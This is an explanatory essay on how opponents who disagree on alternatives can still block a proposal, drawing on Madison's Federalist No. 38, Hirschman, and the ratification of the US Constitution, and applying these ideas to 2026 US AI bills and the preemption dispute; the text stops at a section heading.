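# Opposition to a Regulatory Proposal Whose Critics Lack an Agreed Alternative

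## Opposition without an agreed alternative: the terms

People can defeat a proposal while agreeing on almost nothing except that they dislike it. Suppose a town votes on whether to build a bypass. Forty per cent vote yes. The other 60 per cent vote no, but 25 per cent want the road on the far side of the river, 20 per cent want the old railway reopened instead, and 15 per cent want the town left as it is. The bypass fails, although it had more support than any single alternative. The same thing happens to constitutions, budgets and, lately, bills on artificial intelligence.

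The residents who voted no are a *divided opposition*, people who all oppose a proposal but do not agree on what should replace it. They are also a *blocking coalition*, a set of people large enough, or well enough placed, to stop a proposal, whether or not they could pass one. A *winning coalition* is a set of people able to pass a proposal under the rules that apply. Under simple majority rule the two coalitions need to be about the same size, but the sixty per cent who voted no could not pass a replacement because they do not agree on a route.

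Opponents' position can matter more than their number. A *veto player* is a person or body whose consent is needed to change the status quo. The political scientist George Tsebelis set out the term in his 1995 article *Decision Making in Political Systems*. He divided veto players into institutional ones, such as a president or a legislative chamber, and partisan ones, such as a party whose support keeps a governing coalition in office. In his later book, *Veto Players*, he argues that policy becomes harder to change as the number of veto players grows or as their views move further apart. An American federal bill normally needs the consent of three: the House, the Senate and the president.

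A blocker does not need a formal veto, though. The White House has no vote in the Utah legislature, but it helped stop HB 286, a bill that would have made large AI developers publish safety plans and report incidents. In February 2026 it sent the majority leader of the Utah Senate a letter calling HB 286 "an unfixable bill". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts that the bill had unanimous approval from a House committee but died in the Senate.

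### What a "no" leaves behind

The *status quo* is the set of rules in force when a proposal comes to a decision. The *reversion outcome* is what happens if the proposal fails. In the town, the two are the same if a "no" leaves the old road as it was. They differ if the old bridge will close to lorries in two years whatever the residents decide, because the 15 per cent who like the town as it is then cannot keep it that way by voting against the bypass. When conditions are changing, the reversion outcome can be worse or better than the status quo.

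*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models votes in which one body, such as a school board, makes the only proposal and voters accept or reject it. If they reject it, a "reversion rule", usually fixed by law, determines what the district spends, which might be nothing or last year's budget. Each voter compares the proposal with that fallback, not with their preferred budget, and votes yes if the proposal is at least as good.

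A voter who wants to spend 100, and who minds overspending and underspending equally, will accept any budget up to 120 if a "no" means spending 80, and any budget up to 200 if a "no" means spending nothing. The worse the fall-back is for her, the larger the budget the proposer can get her to accept. Romer and Rosenthal prove a version of this for a whole electorate. So long as the fall-back is below what the median voter wants, lowering it never reduces the budget that a board bent on spending can get passed.

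Their Oregon example shows how much a fall-back can differ from current practice. School districts there needed voters' approval each year for any budget above a statutory sum. That sum grew by roughly 6 per cent a year from a base tied to the district's spending in 1916, regardless of what the schools were spending at the time of the vote.

Romer and Rosenthal use "status quo" for the fall-back itself. In AI policy, that usage would obscure the fact that both the technology and the law around it keep changing while Congress deliberates. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Voting down a federal rule therefore does not preserve state law as it stood on the day of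 the vote.

### What divided opposition is not

The tally of a vote cannot show whether the opposition was divided. The sixty per cent who voted against the bypass would have been united if they had all wanted the road across the river, and that plan would have passed in a second vote the next month. They would also have been united if they had all wanted no change, and the sponsors of the bypass would then have had little reason to complain that their opponents had left the matter unsettled.

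Vote trading is harder to spot from outside. Suppose the town council decides instead of the residents, and a councillor with no strong view on the bypass votes against it because a colleague has promised to support a swimming pool in her ward. Political scientists call this logrolling, and Romer and Rosenthal deliberately leave it out of their model. She isn't voting against the bypass because she objects to the road, so moving it would not change her vote, but a better offer on the pool might.

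### What the critics would accept

Critics who lack an agreed alternative may still have several alternatives among them. A resident who thinks the bypass is a bad idea but has no other idea for dealing with the traffic has none. The railway's supporters have one, as do supporters of the other route, so the opposition as a whole has several. The 15 per cent are content with the status quo, and it is a mistake to criticise them for offering no plan, because they propose to leave things as they are. That criticism has some force only where the status quo is not really available, as when the bridge is about to close.

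Outsiders easily confuse these positions when they interpret a result. In 1999 Australians voted on a specific model of a republic, not the general idea of becoming one. A Canadian member of parliament, in a transcript at openparliament.ca, recalled that most Australians might have supported a republic in principle, but a majority found the model unsatisfactory. If he was right, nobody could infer from the proposal's defeat that most voters were content with the monarchy.

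Reading the White House's letter about Utah's HB 286 as opposition to all rules would be the same error. The letter called the bill "unfixable", so no amendment would have rescued it, but the administration did have an alternative. Five weeks later, the White House published a legislative framework that sought a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports.

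Whether a sponsor can win critics over depends on how compatible their complaints are. *Different objections* are complaints that a single package of amendments could meet. If one resident fears that a proposed road will bring noise to the school, another fears losing a footpath, and a farmer thinks the compensation for his field is too small, then a wall, a footbridge and a larger payment would satisfy all three. Objections are *incompatible objections* when meeting one makes another worse. If hauliers say that two lanes are too few and people who live by the meadow say that two are too many, no width will please both groups, and every concession to the hauliers will lose the sponsor support among the residents.

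Objections that are merely different can become partly incompatible. Adding walls and footbridges to the bypass costs money, which gives a taxpayer who already thought it too expensive more to object to. Whether this happens depends largely on the size of the budget and on whether the sponsor may change anything besides the road.

Asking each group to choose between the proposal and what would happen without it shows how deep the opposition goes. Some of the railway's supporters may well choose the bypass, having voted no in the hope of a better offer next year. If all of them say so, the bypass had a majority over doing nothing from the start. A critic's favourite alternative does not settle this question, because two people who both want a railway above everything else can still disagree about whether a bypass is better than no bypass.

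### The proposals on AI

Bills aimed at the most serious risks from AI mostly concern *frontier models*, meaning models at or near the highest level of general capability. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so drafters often rely on the amount of computation used to train a model. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026, covers only developers who train models using more than 10^26 operations. Utah's HB 286 used the same threshold.

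Under a *licensing regime*, a developer needs official permission before training, using or releasing certain models. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September 2026, would create one. Companies building advanced AI would need a federal charter, and would need federal approval to release an advanced model to the public. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would require independent audits and let the government step in when a model poses a catastrophic risk, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026), but it would not create a licensing regime.

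The Sanders–Casar bill also contains a *pause* and a *superintelligence ban*. A pause is a temporary halt to developing AI above some threshold, usually until a stated condition is met. The bill's pause would last until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has written safety rules. A superintelligence ban is a lasting prohibition on building AI that exceeds human abilities across most intellectual tasks.

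Which systems that ban covers depends on its exact wording. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's own summary of the measure, applies it to systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. Scripps News, reporting on the bill as unveiled, uses only "exceeds". A system that only matches human performance would be banned under the first wording but might not be under the second. Both versions also cover any system able to plan the disempowerment of humanity, whatever its other abilities.

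Because one bill combines all three measures, a legislator who would accept approval before release but not a permanent ban has to vote on them together. A "no" from that legislator would look the same as a "no" from someone who wants no federal rules. The bill was still in committee when Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026) described it, so no legislator had yet faced that choice in a roll call.

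*Preemption* means a federal rule overrides state law. *Floor preemption* overrides only state laws weaker than the federal one. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Trahan and Obernolte circulated a draft in June 2026 that would preempt state AI laws for three years, and that a safety group objected that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The FRONTIER Act of July would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan published an outline that turned this clause into a floor, so stricter state laws would survive.

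The dispute over preemption is a current example of objections that are hard to reconcile. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports on a panel held in Washington on 1 December, where all three speakers agreed that AI needs more oversight. Matt Schruers, the head of CCIA, wanted a consistent standard across all fifty states. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote HB 286, wanted states to keep their authority over matters such as children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud. He said of the three-year provision that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Alan Butler, the head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, wanted Congress to build on the strongest protections that states had already passed.

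A floor would give Butler and Fiefia much of what they want, but states could still set different rules above it, which is the problem Schruers raises. Full preemption would address much of Schruers's concern but little of theirs. The same tension appears in the FRONTIER Act's exemption for state protections for minors. The exemption answers one of Fiefia's concerns, but it could preserve the kind of conflict Schruers described in online safety, where some laws require companies to verify a user's age while restricting the personal data they could use to do it.

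Still, the gap may be narrower than the speakers' positions suggest. Butler also argued that a sufficiently strong federal law could provide a common standard, with the courts settling any direct conflicts. A bill with strict federal duties might therefore attract both him and the industry, if the industry would accept strict duties in exchange for uniform rules. That is far from certain, since Schruers also warned against unnecessary barriers to developing AI. The move to a floor has also caused difficulties so far. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not signed on to Trahan's changes by the start of December, and that she was considering going ahead without him.

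Three questions follow. When can critics who don't agree on a replacement block a proposal? Does their disagreement discredit them, as James Madison argued against the critics of the American Constitution in *Federalist* No. 38, or should each objection be judged separately? Does AI policy fit this pattern, or do its critics, when pressed to choose, share an alternative or prefer the status quo?

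## Madison's argument that divided critics should give way

In the winter of 1787–88 the American states had to decide whether to adopt a constitution that a convention in Philadelphia had drafted the summer before. It would replace the Articles of Confederation, under which a single-chamber Congress could ask the states for money but could not make them pay. James Madison, a delegate from Virginia, defended the plan with Alexander Hamilton and John Jay in a series of newspaper essays, the *Federalist* papers. In *Federalist No. 38*, which New York newspapers printed in January 1788, Madison complained that hardly any two of the plan's opponents, the Antifederalists, wanted the same thing.

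### The patient and the physicians

Madison compares America to a sick man who is getting worse and cannot safely wait. The man calls in the physicians he trusts most, who represent the delegates. They examine him, agree that his condition is critical but curable, and agree on a prescription. Then other people arrive who do not deny that he is ill but tell him the medicine will kill him. Madison thinks the patient may reasonably ask these people to agree on some other remedy first, and that if they cannot, he would be prudent to take the medicine.

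Madison then lists the critics' objections. The first critic rejects the Constitution because it sets up a government over individuals instead of a league of states. The second accepts such a government but wants it to have less power. The third objects only to the lack of a bill of rights. The fourth also wants a bill of rights, but one that protects the states instead of individuals. The fifth thinks any bill of rights is superfluous and objects to federal power over the times and places of elections. A critic from a large state resents the states' equal votes in the Senate, while one from a small state fears their unequal votes in the House. Some critics say Congress will have too many members to be affordable, and others say it will have too few to represent the people. Some predict that the plan will lead to monarchy, others to aristocracy. Even the critics who agree that the Senate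 should not try impeachments disagree about whether judges should.

Madison then imagines that the country accepted these critics' opinion of themselves and made them a second convention, with full powers to rewrite the work of the first. He leaves his readers to guess how that would go. If the Constitution took effect in the meantime and lasted "not until a BETTER, but until ANOTHER should be agreed upon", he gives it as good a chance of immortality as the laws of Sparta. Their founder, Lycurgus, ruled that they could not be changed until he returned from exile, and then died abroad.

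Madison then compares the Constitution with the Articles of Confederation. Nobody refuses to swap brass for silver because the silver contains some alloy, he writes, and nobody stays in a collapsing house because the new one lacks a porch. The Constitution need not be perfect, as long as the Confederation is "more imperfect". He goes through the main complaints and finds that most apply with more force to the Articles. Critics fear a federal government with unlimited power to raise money and troops, but the existing Congress already had that power on paper. They dislike mixing the branches of government, but that Congress held every federal power in a single body. The Articles also lacked a bill of rights, and they allowed the importation of slaves indefinitely, while the Constitution would allow it for twenty years.

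Madison expects the reply that these powers were harmless because Congress depended on the states to carry them out. He answers that Congress was already exceeding its limits. It had taken over the western territory, set up governments there and laid down terms for admitting new states, all without any authority under the Articles. He does not blame Congress, since somebody had to act, but he concludes that a government without adequate legal powers must either fall apart or seize them, so rejecting the Constitution would not have preserved the status quo.

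### The premises

The argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. The critics admit that the country is in danger.
2. They admit that it needs a remedy soon.
3. The proposal comes from advisers whom the country chose and who were unanimous.
4. The critics agree neither on what is wrong with the proposal nor on what should replace it.
5. The proposal, whatever its faults, is better than the status quo.
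6. So the country should adopt it.

Madison's argument depends mainly on comparing the Constitution with the status quo, the Confederation. If these are the only options and the Constitution is better, the country should adopt it whether or not its critics agree with each other. Their disagreement matters because a second convention might write a better constitution. Madison uses the disagreement to argue that no second convention will produce one.

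Some critics denied both the danger and the need for hurry, although Madison says nobody did. The "Federal Farmer", a pseudonymous Antifederalist whom Hamilton considered the most persuasive of them, wrote in his first letter that the country was at peace and in no immediate danger, and that people who want to rush a measure through tend to announce a crisis. Patrick Henry of Virginia would not attend the Convention because he "smelt a rat", as the law professor Joerg Knipprath recounts in Constituting America's *Federalist No. 38* (2010). Madison partly concedes the point near the end of the essay when he complains of "advocates for the system" then in force, who can hardly all have thought the Confederation was dying.

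Madison's description of the physicians is also too generous. The state delegations present at the end were unanimous, but the individual delegates were not. The state legislatures had sent most of them to revise the Articles, and Robert Yates of New York left when the Convention went further than that. Knipprath writes that George Mason and Elbridge Gerry declined to sign after the Convention refused to consider a bill of rights. Edmund Randolph of Virginia did not sign either. Even the delegates who signed had not all wanted the same prescription. By the count in Knipprath's essay for Constituting America, Madison made or strongly supported 71 proposals at the Convention and lost the vote on 40 of them.

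That record helps Madison in one respect, though, because he preferred this constitution to the Articles even though he would have written a considerably different one. He was asking the critics to do as he had done and compare the plan with the alternative they would actually get, rather than with their favourite.

Madison exaggerates when he claims that no two critics agreed, since two of the first four objectors in his own list want a bill of rights. Knipprath, who believes Yates wrote the "Brutus" essays, points out that Brutus often suggested alternatives. George Clinton, the governor of New York, favoured adopting the Constitution on condition of amendments, and historians have since found much more that the Antifederalists had in common. Madison also gives no names. Gathering complaints from a whole country can make the opposition look confused even if each objector is consistent.

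### Disagreement as evidence

Even if the critics had been as divided as Madison said, their division would not have been evidence that the Constitution was right. If five walkers lost in a wood point in five directions, at least four of them are wrong, but that does not make a sixth walker's direction correct. Madison's patient finds the objectors "differing as much from one another as from his first counsellors", so the counsellors are part of the disagreement too. If he trusts them, it has to be because they are competent and agree with each other, and the objectors' disagreement is not evidence of either.

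An earlier passage in the essay has a better argument for discounting the critics. Madison says that the states suggested many amendments when they considered the Articles of Confederation, but none touched on the great fault that experience later exposed. (He partly exempts New Jersey, which had asked for Congress to control foreign trade.) If objectors are so bad at predicting a constitution's real defects, their warnings deserve less weight. But the people who drafted the Articles had also missed the fault, so the episode is a reason to distrust anyone's forecast about a new constitution, including Madison's that this one would work.

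Variety among the objections can even count against a proposal. A reader might think that each of five objections has a 20 per cent chance of being fatal, and that they are independent, so learning that one was mistaken would not change her estimate for the others. Each has an 80 per cent chance of being mistaken, so the chance that all five are mistaken is 0.8^5, or about 33 per cent, and the chance that at least one is fatal is about 67 per cent. She should therefore expect the plan to have a fatal fault, even though she thinks each objection is probably mistaken. If all five critics had made the same objection, the chance would have stayed at 20 per cent.

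The result depends heavily on the starting figure. If five independent objections each have a 5 per cent chance of being fatal, the chance that at least one is fatal is only 23 per cent. The objections may also not be independent. If all five come from one suspicion, such as that a distant government will always abuse its powers, they will tend to be right or wrong together, and the chance that at least one is fatal will be closer to the chance for a single objection.

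A government cannot be both too strong and too weak for the same purpose, so the chances of the two cannot add up to more than 100 per cent. If one critic is 70 per cent sure that it is too strong and another is 70 per cent sure that it is too weak, at least one of them is overconfident, and a reader who trusts them equally can give neither objection more than 50 per cent. This helps Madison because it limits how far anyone can believe his opponents, but it does not show that the government is the right strength. A reader who gives each objection a 20 per cent chance of being right still has a 40 per cent chance that the government is either too strong or too weak. That is slightly more than the 36 per cent chance that at least one of two independent objections is right, if each has a 20 per cent chance.

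Fewer of the objections Madison pairs contradict each other than his arrangement suggests. "It will end in monarchy" and "it will end in aristocracy" probably do. But a Congress can be too small to represent the people properly and also larger than the country can afford, so those two critics may both be right about the facts. The sponsor cannot satisfy both, as with the hauliers and the people by the meadow, but this political difficulty does not show that either critic reasoned badly.

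Madison's argument also depends heavily on what "fatal" means. If it means that the plan has a serious fault, Madison can accept the 67 per cent and reply that the Confederation has worse faults. If it means that adopting the plan would leave the country worse off than rejecting it, the 67 per cent is a strong case for voting no, unless the plan would do much more good if it succeeded than harm if it failed.

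### "Something must be done"

Without the comparison with the status quo, Madison's argument would be close to a known fallacy. *The politician's fallacy and the politician's apology* (2007), a post on Microsoft's developer blog, takes it from the British television comedy *Yes, Minister*: something must be done, this is something, therefore we must do it. The first premise calls for some action, and the second says only that this is one. Neither shows that it is better than other actions or than doing nothing.

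The story of the patient, read alone, has much the same form. The man needs a remedy, this is a remedy, and nobody can agree on another. The physicians' standing keeps the argument from being the plain fallacy, so the delegates who refused to sign are a problem for Madison. His comparison of brass and silver is stronger, because there he argues point by point that the new plan is better.

Urgency sometimes justifies accepting a plan that nobody thinks is the best. In *Politician's syllogism*, David Wheeler, who rejects the fallacy from both the left and the right, cites General Patton's view that a good plan now is better than a perfect plan next week, but adds that it has to be a good plan. Madison's critics could say the same about his medicine, and telling them that time was short would not answer their objection.

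### Critics who contradict themselves

Madison's objectors mostly contradict one another, but some opponents of reform also contradict themselves. The economist Albert Hirschman studied how opponents of reform argue, first in a lecture, *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric* (1988), and then in a book, *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991). The book sorts the usual objections to reform since the French Revolution into three types. The *perversity* argument is that a reform will worsen the problem it is supposed to solve. The *futility* argument is that it will make no difference. The *jeopardy* argument is that it will endanger something valuable that people have already won. In this scheme, the Antifederalists who predicted a monarchy were making a jeopardy argument, since they thought the Constitution would endanger the liberty won in the American Revolution.

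Jeopardy is compatible with either perversity or futility, since a law might fail at its purpose and also damage something else. Perversity and futility are harder to combine, because a measure that changes nothing cannot make matters worse. A reviewer of the book in Chronicles, a conservative magazine, recounts Hirschman's example of welfare payments. If the payments corrupt the poor, they must be reaching the poor, but the futility argument is that the money goes to other people. The reviewer reasonably doubts that this is a contradiction in practice. The two arguments contradict each other only if each is about all of the money, and part of it could go to middle-class administrators while the rest harmed the people who received it.

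People do use the arguments together. *Reactionary Rhetoric and Liberal Legal Academia* (2014), an article in the *Yale Law Journal*, finds all three in what mainstream critics wrote against the Civil Rights Act of 1964. A post at Crooked Timber, an academic blog, makes a similar complaint about global warming and other issues, where opponents either give inconsistent responses all at once or switch between them. A critic who says both that a law will have no effect and that it will ruin an industry should explain how he can hold both views. But if two critics make one claim each, neither is being inconsistent, and a sponsor who treats them as a single confused opponent is using the same trick Madison used in his catalogue.

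Sorting an objection into one of Hirschman's types does not refute it. The Mises Review complains that, unless a critic attacks a proposal's aims, virtually the only way to oppose it is to say that it will fail, backfire or sacrifice too much. Dunn (1991), in *A New Book by Albert Hirschman*, accepts that all three arguments are easy to misuse but thinks they can also give very urgent warnings. He considers futility the weakest of the three reasons for not acting, since a measure with no important consequences is less alarming than one that will certainly do harm.

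It is sensible to check whether each objection is true. Sunstein (2022), in *The rhetoric of reaction redux*, finds that the three objections are often speculation without evidence but that each is sometimes true. He cites an argument that enrolling workers in a pension automatically can reduce total saving. More workers join, but if the scheme sets their contributions at 3 per cent of pay, many may save less than they would have chosen for themselves. Researchers can find out whether this perverse effect has happened by looking at figures on saving, but not by looking for contradictions among the scheme's critics.

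In The American Prospect, Hirschman described reformers' counterpart to the perversity argument, which is that the country is in such desperate trouble that it must act at once, whatever the consequences. He called this a kind of blackmail and thought reformers could give it up more easily than any of their other stock arguments. Madison's dying patient is an early example, though Madison did go on to discuss the consequences. The warning can also be true. The reviewer in Chronicles cites Chiang Kai-shek, who put off land reform in mainland China and ended up in exile on Taiwan.

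Hirschman's history also gives some support to Madison's demand for an alternative. From the last third of the nineteenth century, many writers attacked universal suffrage and parliamentary government, warning of terrible dangers but proposing almost no other institutions. Hirschman holds them partly responsible for the destruction of democracy in Italy and Germany between the wars. If he is right, critics can help discredit an arrangement without having thought about what will replace it, and it is fair to press them on that.

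### When the argument holds

Madison's argument succeeds against a critic who prefers the proposal to whatever would follow its rejection. If a critic objected only to the missing bill of rights but still preferred the Constitution to a Confederation in decline, and no improved version was coming, voting no would get him something he liked less. The same is true of a critic who wanted fewer federal powers but also preferred the Constitution to the Confederation. If all the critics have this preference, then by their own standards the proposal is better than what would follow its rejection, even if they agree about nothing else.

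Madison's argument fails against anyone who thought the Constitution would be worse than the Confederation. A critic who expected the Constitution to end in tyranny, and thought the Confederation would get by, had good reason to vote no. Hearing that his neighbour was worried about the cost of Congress gave him no reason to change his mind. Madison could only try to persuade him that the Confederation would not get by. His evidence was Congress's handling of the western territory, but Knipprath notes that a reader could draw the opposite lesson from it, that such an energetic Congress did not need to be changed.

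The argument can also fail when the proposal is better on average than the status quo, if adopting it is hard to reverse. Suppose a plan has a 70 per cent chance of turning out well, with a value of 50, and a 30 per cent chance of turning out badly, with a value of −100, while the status quo has a value of 0. Adopting the plan is then worth 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 100 = 5 on average, which is better than the status quo. But if a year's delay would lose 10 and show whether the plan was good, waiting would be worth 0.7 × 50 − 10 = 25, because the country would adopt the plan only if it was good. If the country could instead repeal a bad plan after losing only 20, adopting it at once would be worth 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 20 = 29, which is better than waiting.

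Madison answered the case for waiting by arguing that any errors in the Constitution would come from inexperience with such governments, and that only "an actual trial" would reveal them. If so, another year of debate would reveal little. But a trial is only worth running if the country can act on the result, and his joke about the second convention gives reason to doubt that it could. Critics who could not agree on a replacement in 1788 would probably not agree on one ten years later, and the Constitution might then stay in force long after most people had come to dislike it. Amendment offered a partial remedy, because the Constitution required the consent of only three-quarters of the states to any change, while the Articles had required all thirteen.

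## How the American Constitution was ratified over a divided opposition

Opponents of the Constitution had enough support to defeat it in several states, and in New York they won more than two-thirds of the seats in the ratifying convention. Even so, eleven states had ratified it by the end of July 1788, and the other two did so within the next two years.

### One text and thirteen decisions

Congress asked each state to hold a convention that would accept or reject the Constitution as a whole. Richard Henry Lee, a Virginian in Congress, had proposed amendments before the Constitution was sent to the states, but Congress would not debate their substance and left them out of its journal, according to the Center for the Study of the American Constitution's *New York Legislature Recommends the Calling of a Second Constitutional Convention* (2024). In a newspaper essay of November 1787, which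 editors now call *Antifederalist No. 50*, "An Old Whig" complained that asking conventions for "their assent and ratification" seemed to leave them no power to propose changes, or even to reject the Constitution.

Changing the Articles required the consent of all thirteen states, but the Constitution needed only nine ratifications to take effect among the states that ratified it, so its opponents had to win in five states to stop it. The nine-state rule also meant that refusing to ratify had worse consequences as time passed. A state that rejected the Constitution in December 1787 would have stayed in the Confederation with its neighbours, but once nine had ratified, it would have been alone outside the new union.

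If Virginia had stayed outside the Union, according to Labunski's *The Second Convention Movement, 1787-1789*, it could not have applied for amendments or voted on them, and George Washington could not have become president. But Labunski also thinks there would have been no union without Virginia, partly because many people had accepted the Constitution only in the expectation that Washington would lead the government. New York, which voted a month later, had less leverage.

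| State | Date | Result | States already in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | 6 February 1788 | ratified, 187 to 168 | 5 |
| New Hampshire | 21 June 1788 | ratified, 57 to 47 | 8 |
| Virginia | 25 June 1788 | ratified, 89 to 79 | 9 |
| New York | 26 July 1788 | ratified, 30 to 27 | 10 |
| North Carolina | 1 August 1788 | declined to ratify, 184 to 84 | 11 |
| North Carolina | November 1789 | ratified, 195 to 77 | 11 |
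| Rhode Island | 29 May 1790 | ratified, 34 to 32 | 12 |

A day-by-day history from Concordia University Irvine gives the same count for Massachusetts, with nine delegates absent, and the Center's documents confirm the New York vote. The figures for New Hampshire and Virginia are the standard ones. For North Carolina's first convention, NCpedia gives 184 to 84 on 1 August, while the Concordia history gives 184 to 83 on 2 August.

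The opposition came very close to winning. If six supporters in New Hampshire, six in Virginia and two in New York had voted no, those states would have joined North Carolina and Rhode Island in refusing, and only eight would have ratified. Those fourteen were among 329 delegates who voted in the three conventions. Even fewer might have been enough, because New York's delegates knew when they voted that ten states had already ratified.

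In New York, the Federalists, as the Constitution's supporters called themselves, favoured debating the text paragraph by paragraph to delay the vote until a ninth state had ratified. They arranged for express riders to bring the news. New York's Antifederalists tried to coordinate amendments with critics in other states, but seven states had already ratified by the time Governor Clinton wrote to Randolph in Virginia about it. Antifederalists also had trouble getting into print. Only 12 of nearly 100 American newspapers would publish essays against the Constitution, according to a review in the Claremont Review of Books.

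### Two states that refused

Rhode Island's legislature repeatedly declined to call a convention. Instead, it put the Constitution to a vote in the towns on 24 March 1788, and the voters rejected it. *The Struggle to Call a State Convention* (2024), from the Center for the Study of the American Constitution, gives the count as 2,714 to 238. The Rhode Island State Archives' *Votes on the ratification of the Constitution, 1788* finds errors in the official addition and gets 2,711 to 239 from the towns' own reports. Federalists in Newport and Providence boycotted the vote, and only one of Providence's about five hundred eligible voters took part, so both totals overstate how united the state was against the Constitution.

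Many Rhode Islanders had reason to vote no because the Constitution banned state paper money, and the ruling Country party was paying off the state's debt in paper money that had lost value. As an alternative, the legislature told Congress that some of the Constitution's provisions could be added to the Articles, and that it would let Congress regulate trade so that the country could pay its debts. But changing the Articles required every state's agreement, and six had already ratified the Constitution. Rhode Island joined in May 1790, the same month that the federal Senate passed a bill to cut off trade with it.

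North Carolina's convention voted neither to ratify nor to reject the Constitution, and asked for a declaration of rights and 26 other amendments before it would ratify. By then its refusal could not stop the new government, and according to NCpedia, few delegates intended it to. Willie Jones, who led the opposition, thought staying out for a while was the best way to get amendments, and he was confident that the other states would admit North Carolina whenever it wanted to join. He saw little risk in refusing, unlike most of the New Yorkers who changed sides. The state ratified at a second convention after assurances that a declaration of rights would follow. It is hard to tell how much its refusal helped secure that declaration, since Madison had other reasons to want it.

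### Amendments before ratification or after it

Critics who wanted changes could make ratification conditional on *prior amendments*, which the other states would have to accept first, or ratify at once and attach *recommended amendments*, which nobody was obliged to adopt.

Massachusetts was the first state to recommend amendments when it ratified. Governor John Hancock proposed them, and Samuel Adams seconded him. According to Concordia University Irvine, Adams admitted to doubts about the Constitution but thought the proposal would help remove them and would carry great weight coming from so important a state. Five more states ratified by the end of July, and all but Maryland recommended amendments.

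At Virginia's convention, Patrick Henry considered ratifying the Constitution first and amending it later absurd, and compared it to going into a dungeon in order to get out. He calculated that under the Constitution, four small states with less than a tenth of the country's population could block any amendment. Francis Corbin, a supporter of the Constitution, replied that amending it before ratification would require another federal convention and then another convention in every state. If the other states rejected Virginia's conditions, Virginia would be out of the Union. Madison asked whether every other state would not feel equally entitled to submit a list of amendments as long as Virginia's.

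Henry was right that recommending amendments was weaker than making them a condition of ratification, but recommendations let some critics vote yes without giving up their objections. Randolph, a delegate who had not signed the Constitution, urged Virginia to ratify it while still asking for a second convention. Critics like him, who preferred a flawed union to none, could accept recommended amendments, but these offered nothing to critics who wanted to keep a league of states.

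### New York's majority comes apart

Most of New York's Antifederalists agreed that the Constitution needed amending but disagreed about how to ensure it. According to the Center for the Study of the American Constitution's *New York Ratifies the Constitution* (2024), outright rejection was no longer practical once ten states had ratified. Some Antifederalists wanted to ratify on condition that certain amendments passed, and others for a fixed number of years, after which New York would leave if the amendments had not come. The most conciliatory would settle for recommended amendments.

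On 17 July the convention voted 41 to 20 against a Federalist plan for ratification with recommended amendments. Two days later it voted 41 to 18 to take up a plan for conditional ratification from the Antifederalist John Lansing. On 23 July another Antifederalist, Samuel Jones, moved to replace the words "upon condition" with "in full confidence", and his motion passed 31 to 29.

Melancton Smith, who managed the Antifederalists' business on the floor, supported Jones. He had concluded that Congress would never accept a ratification that required amendments first, so insisting on them would keep New York out of the Union and make a bill of rights less likely. Samuel Osgood, a member of the Confederation's Board of Treasury, had also written to Smith and Jones about the timetable. According to Concordia University Irvine, Congress had before it a report proposing to convene the new government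 the following February, and was waiting only because it expected New York to decide soon. Lansing made one more attempt, proposing that New York keep a right to leave the Union if amendments did not follow within a set time. Hamilton read out a letter from Madison warning that Congress would not treat a conditional ratification as valid, and Lansing's proposal lost by 31 to 28.

In letters to their allies that autumn, Smith and other Antifederalists claimed that the delegates who switched had changed their minds about what was expedient but kept their principles. The letters appear in the Center for the Study of the American Constitution's *New York Antifederalist Society* (2024). Smith helped draft them and had a motive for playing down the quarrel, but the voting record supports him, because the motions that divided the Antifederalists were all about what to do if amendments did not come.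 Madison had predicted that the critics would fail because they lacked an agreed remedy. In New York they largely had one, but they split over whether to risk staying outside the Union to get it.

### The campaign for a second convention

The Federalists were a minority in New York and needed some Antifederalist votes. In return they agreed to a circular letter asking the other states to help call a second general convention, and the delegates approved it unanimously. John Jay, the letter's main author, had published a pamphlet in April arguing that such a convention would be too partisan to agree on anything. The *Circular Letter from the Convention of the State of New-York* explained that a majority of the delegates found several articles so objectionable that only confidence in a revision, and reluctance to separate from the other states, had persuaded enough of them to ratify.

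The idea dated from Philadelphia, where Randolph had moved that a second convention consider the states' amendments. George Mason, who wanted more protection for individual rights and for the South, seconded him. Gouverneur Morris of Pennsylvania had also said he wanted another convention, but one firm enough to create a "vigorous Government", which he thought the delegates were afraid to do. Charles Pinckney of South Carolina warned that delegates to a second convention, arriving with conflicting instructions, "will never agree". The state delegations rejected Randolph's motion unanimously. Mason and Morris supported the same procedure for nearly opposite purposes, which is good evidence for Madison's charge.

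Madison told Washington that New York's letter had "a most pestilent tendency", but only Virginia and New York applied for a convention. Congress had to call one if two-thirds of the states applied, which meant eight of the eleven then in the Union. Pennsylvania's assembly voted 38 to 24 against recommending the letter. Massachusetts replied that a convention would be expensive and dangerous. In Connecticut's lower house, nobody asked for a discussion, not even the Antifederalists' leader. North Carolina appointed five delegates, and nine Rhode Island towns voted in favour and five against, but neither state could apply because neither had ratified. Their refusal to join deprived the campaign of two likely supporters, although four applications would still have been far too few.

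No second convention met, so Madison's prediction that it would end in discord was never tested. One vote in New York's Assembly suggests that he was right to worry about how much it might try to change. Brockholst Livingston, a Federalist, moved to limit the convention to amendments the states had already proposed, but the motion failed, 37 to 10.

### What the First Congress conceded

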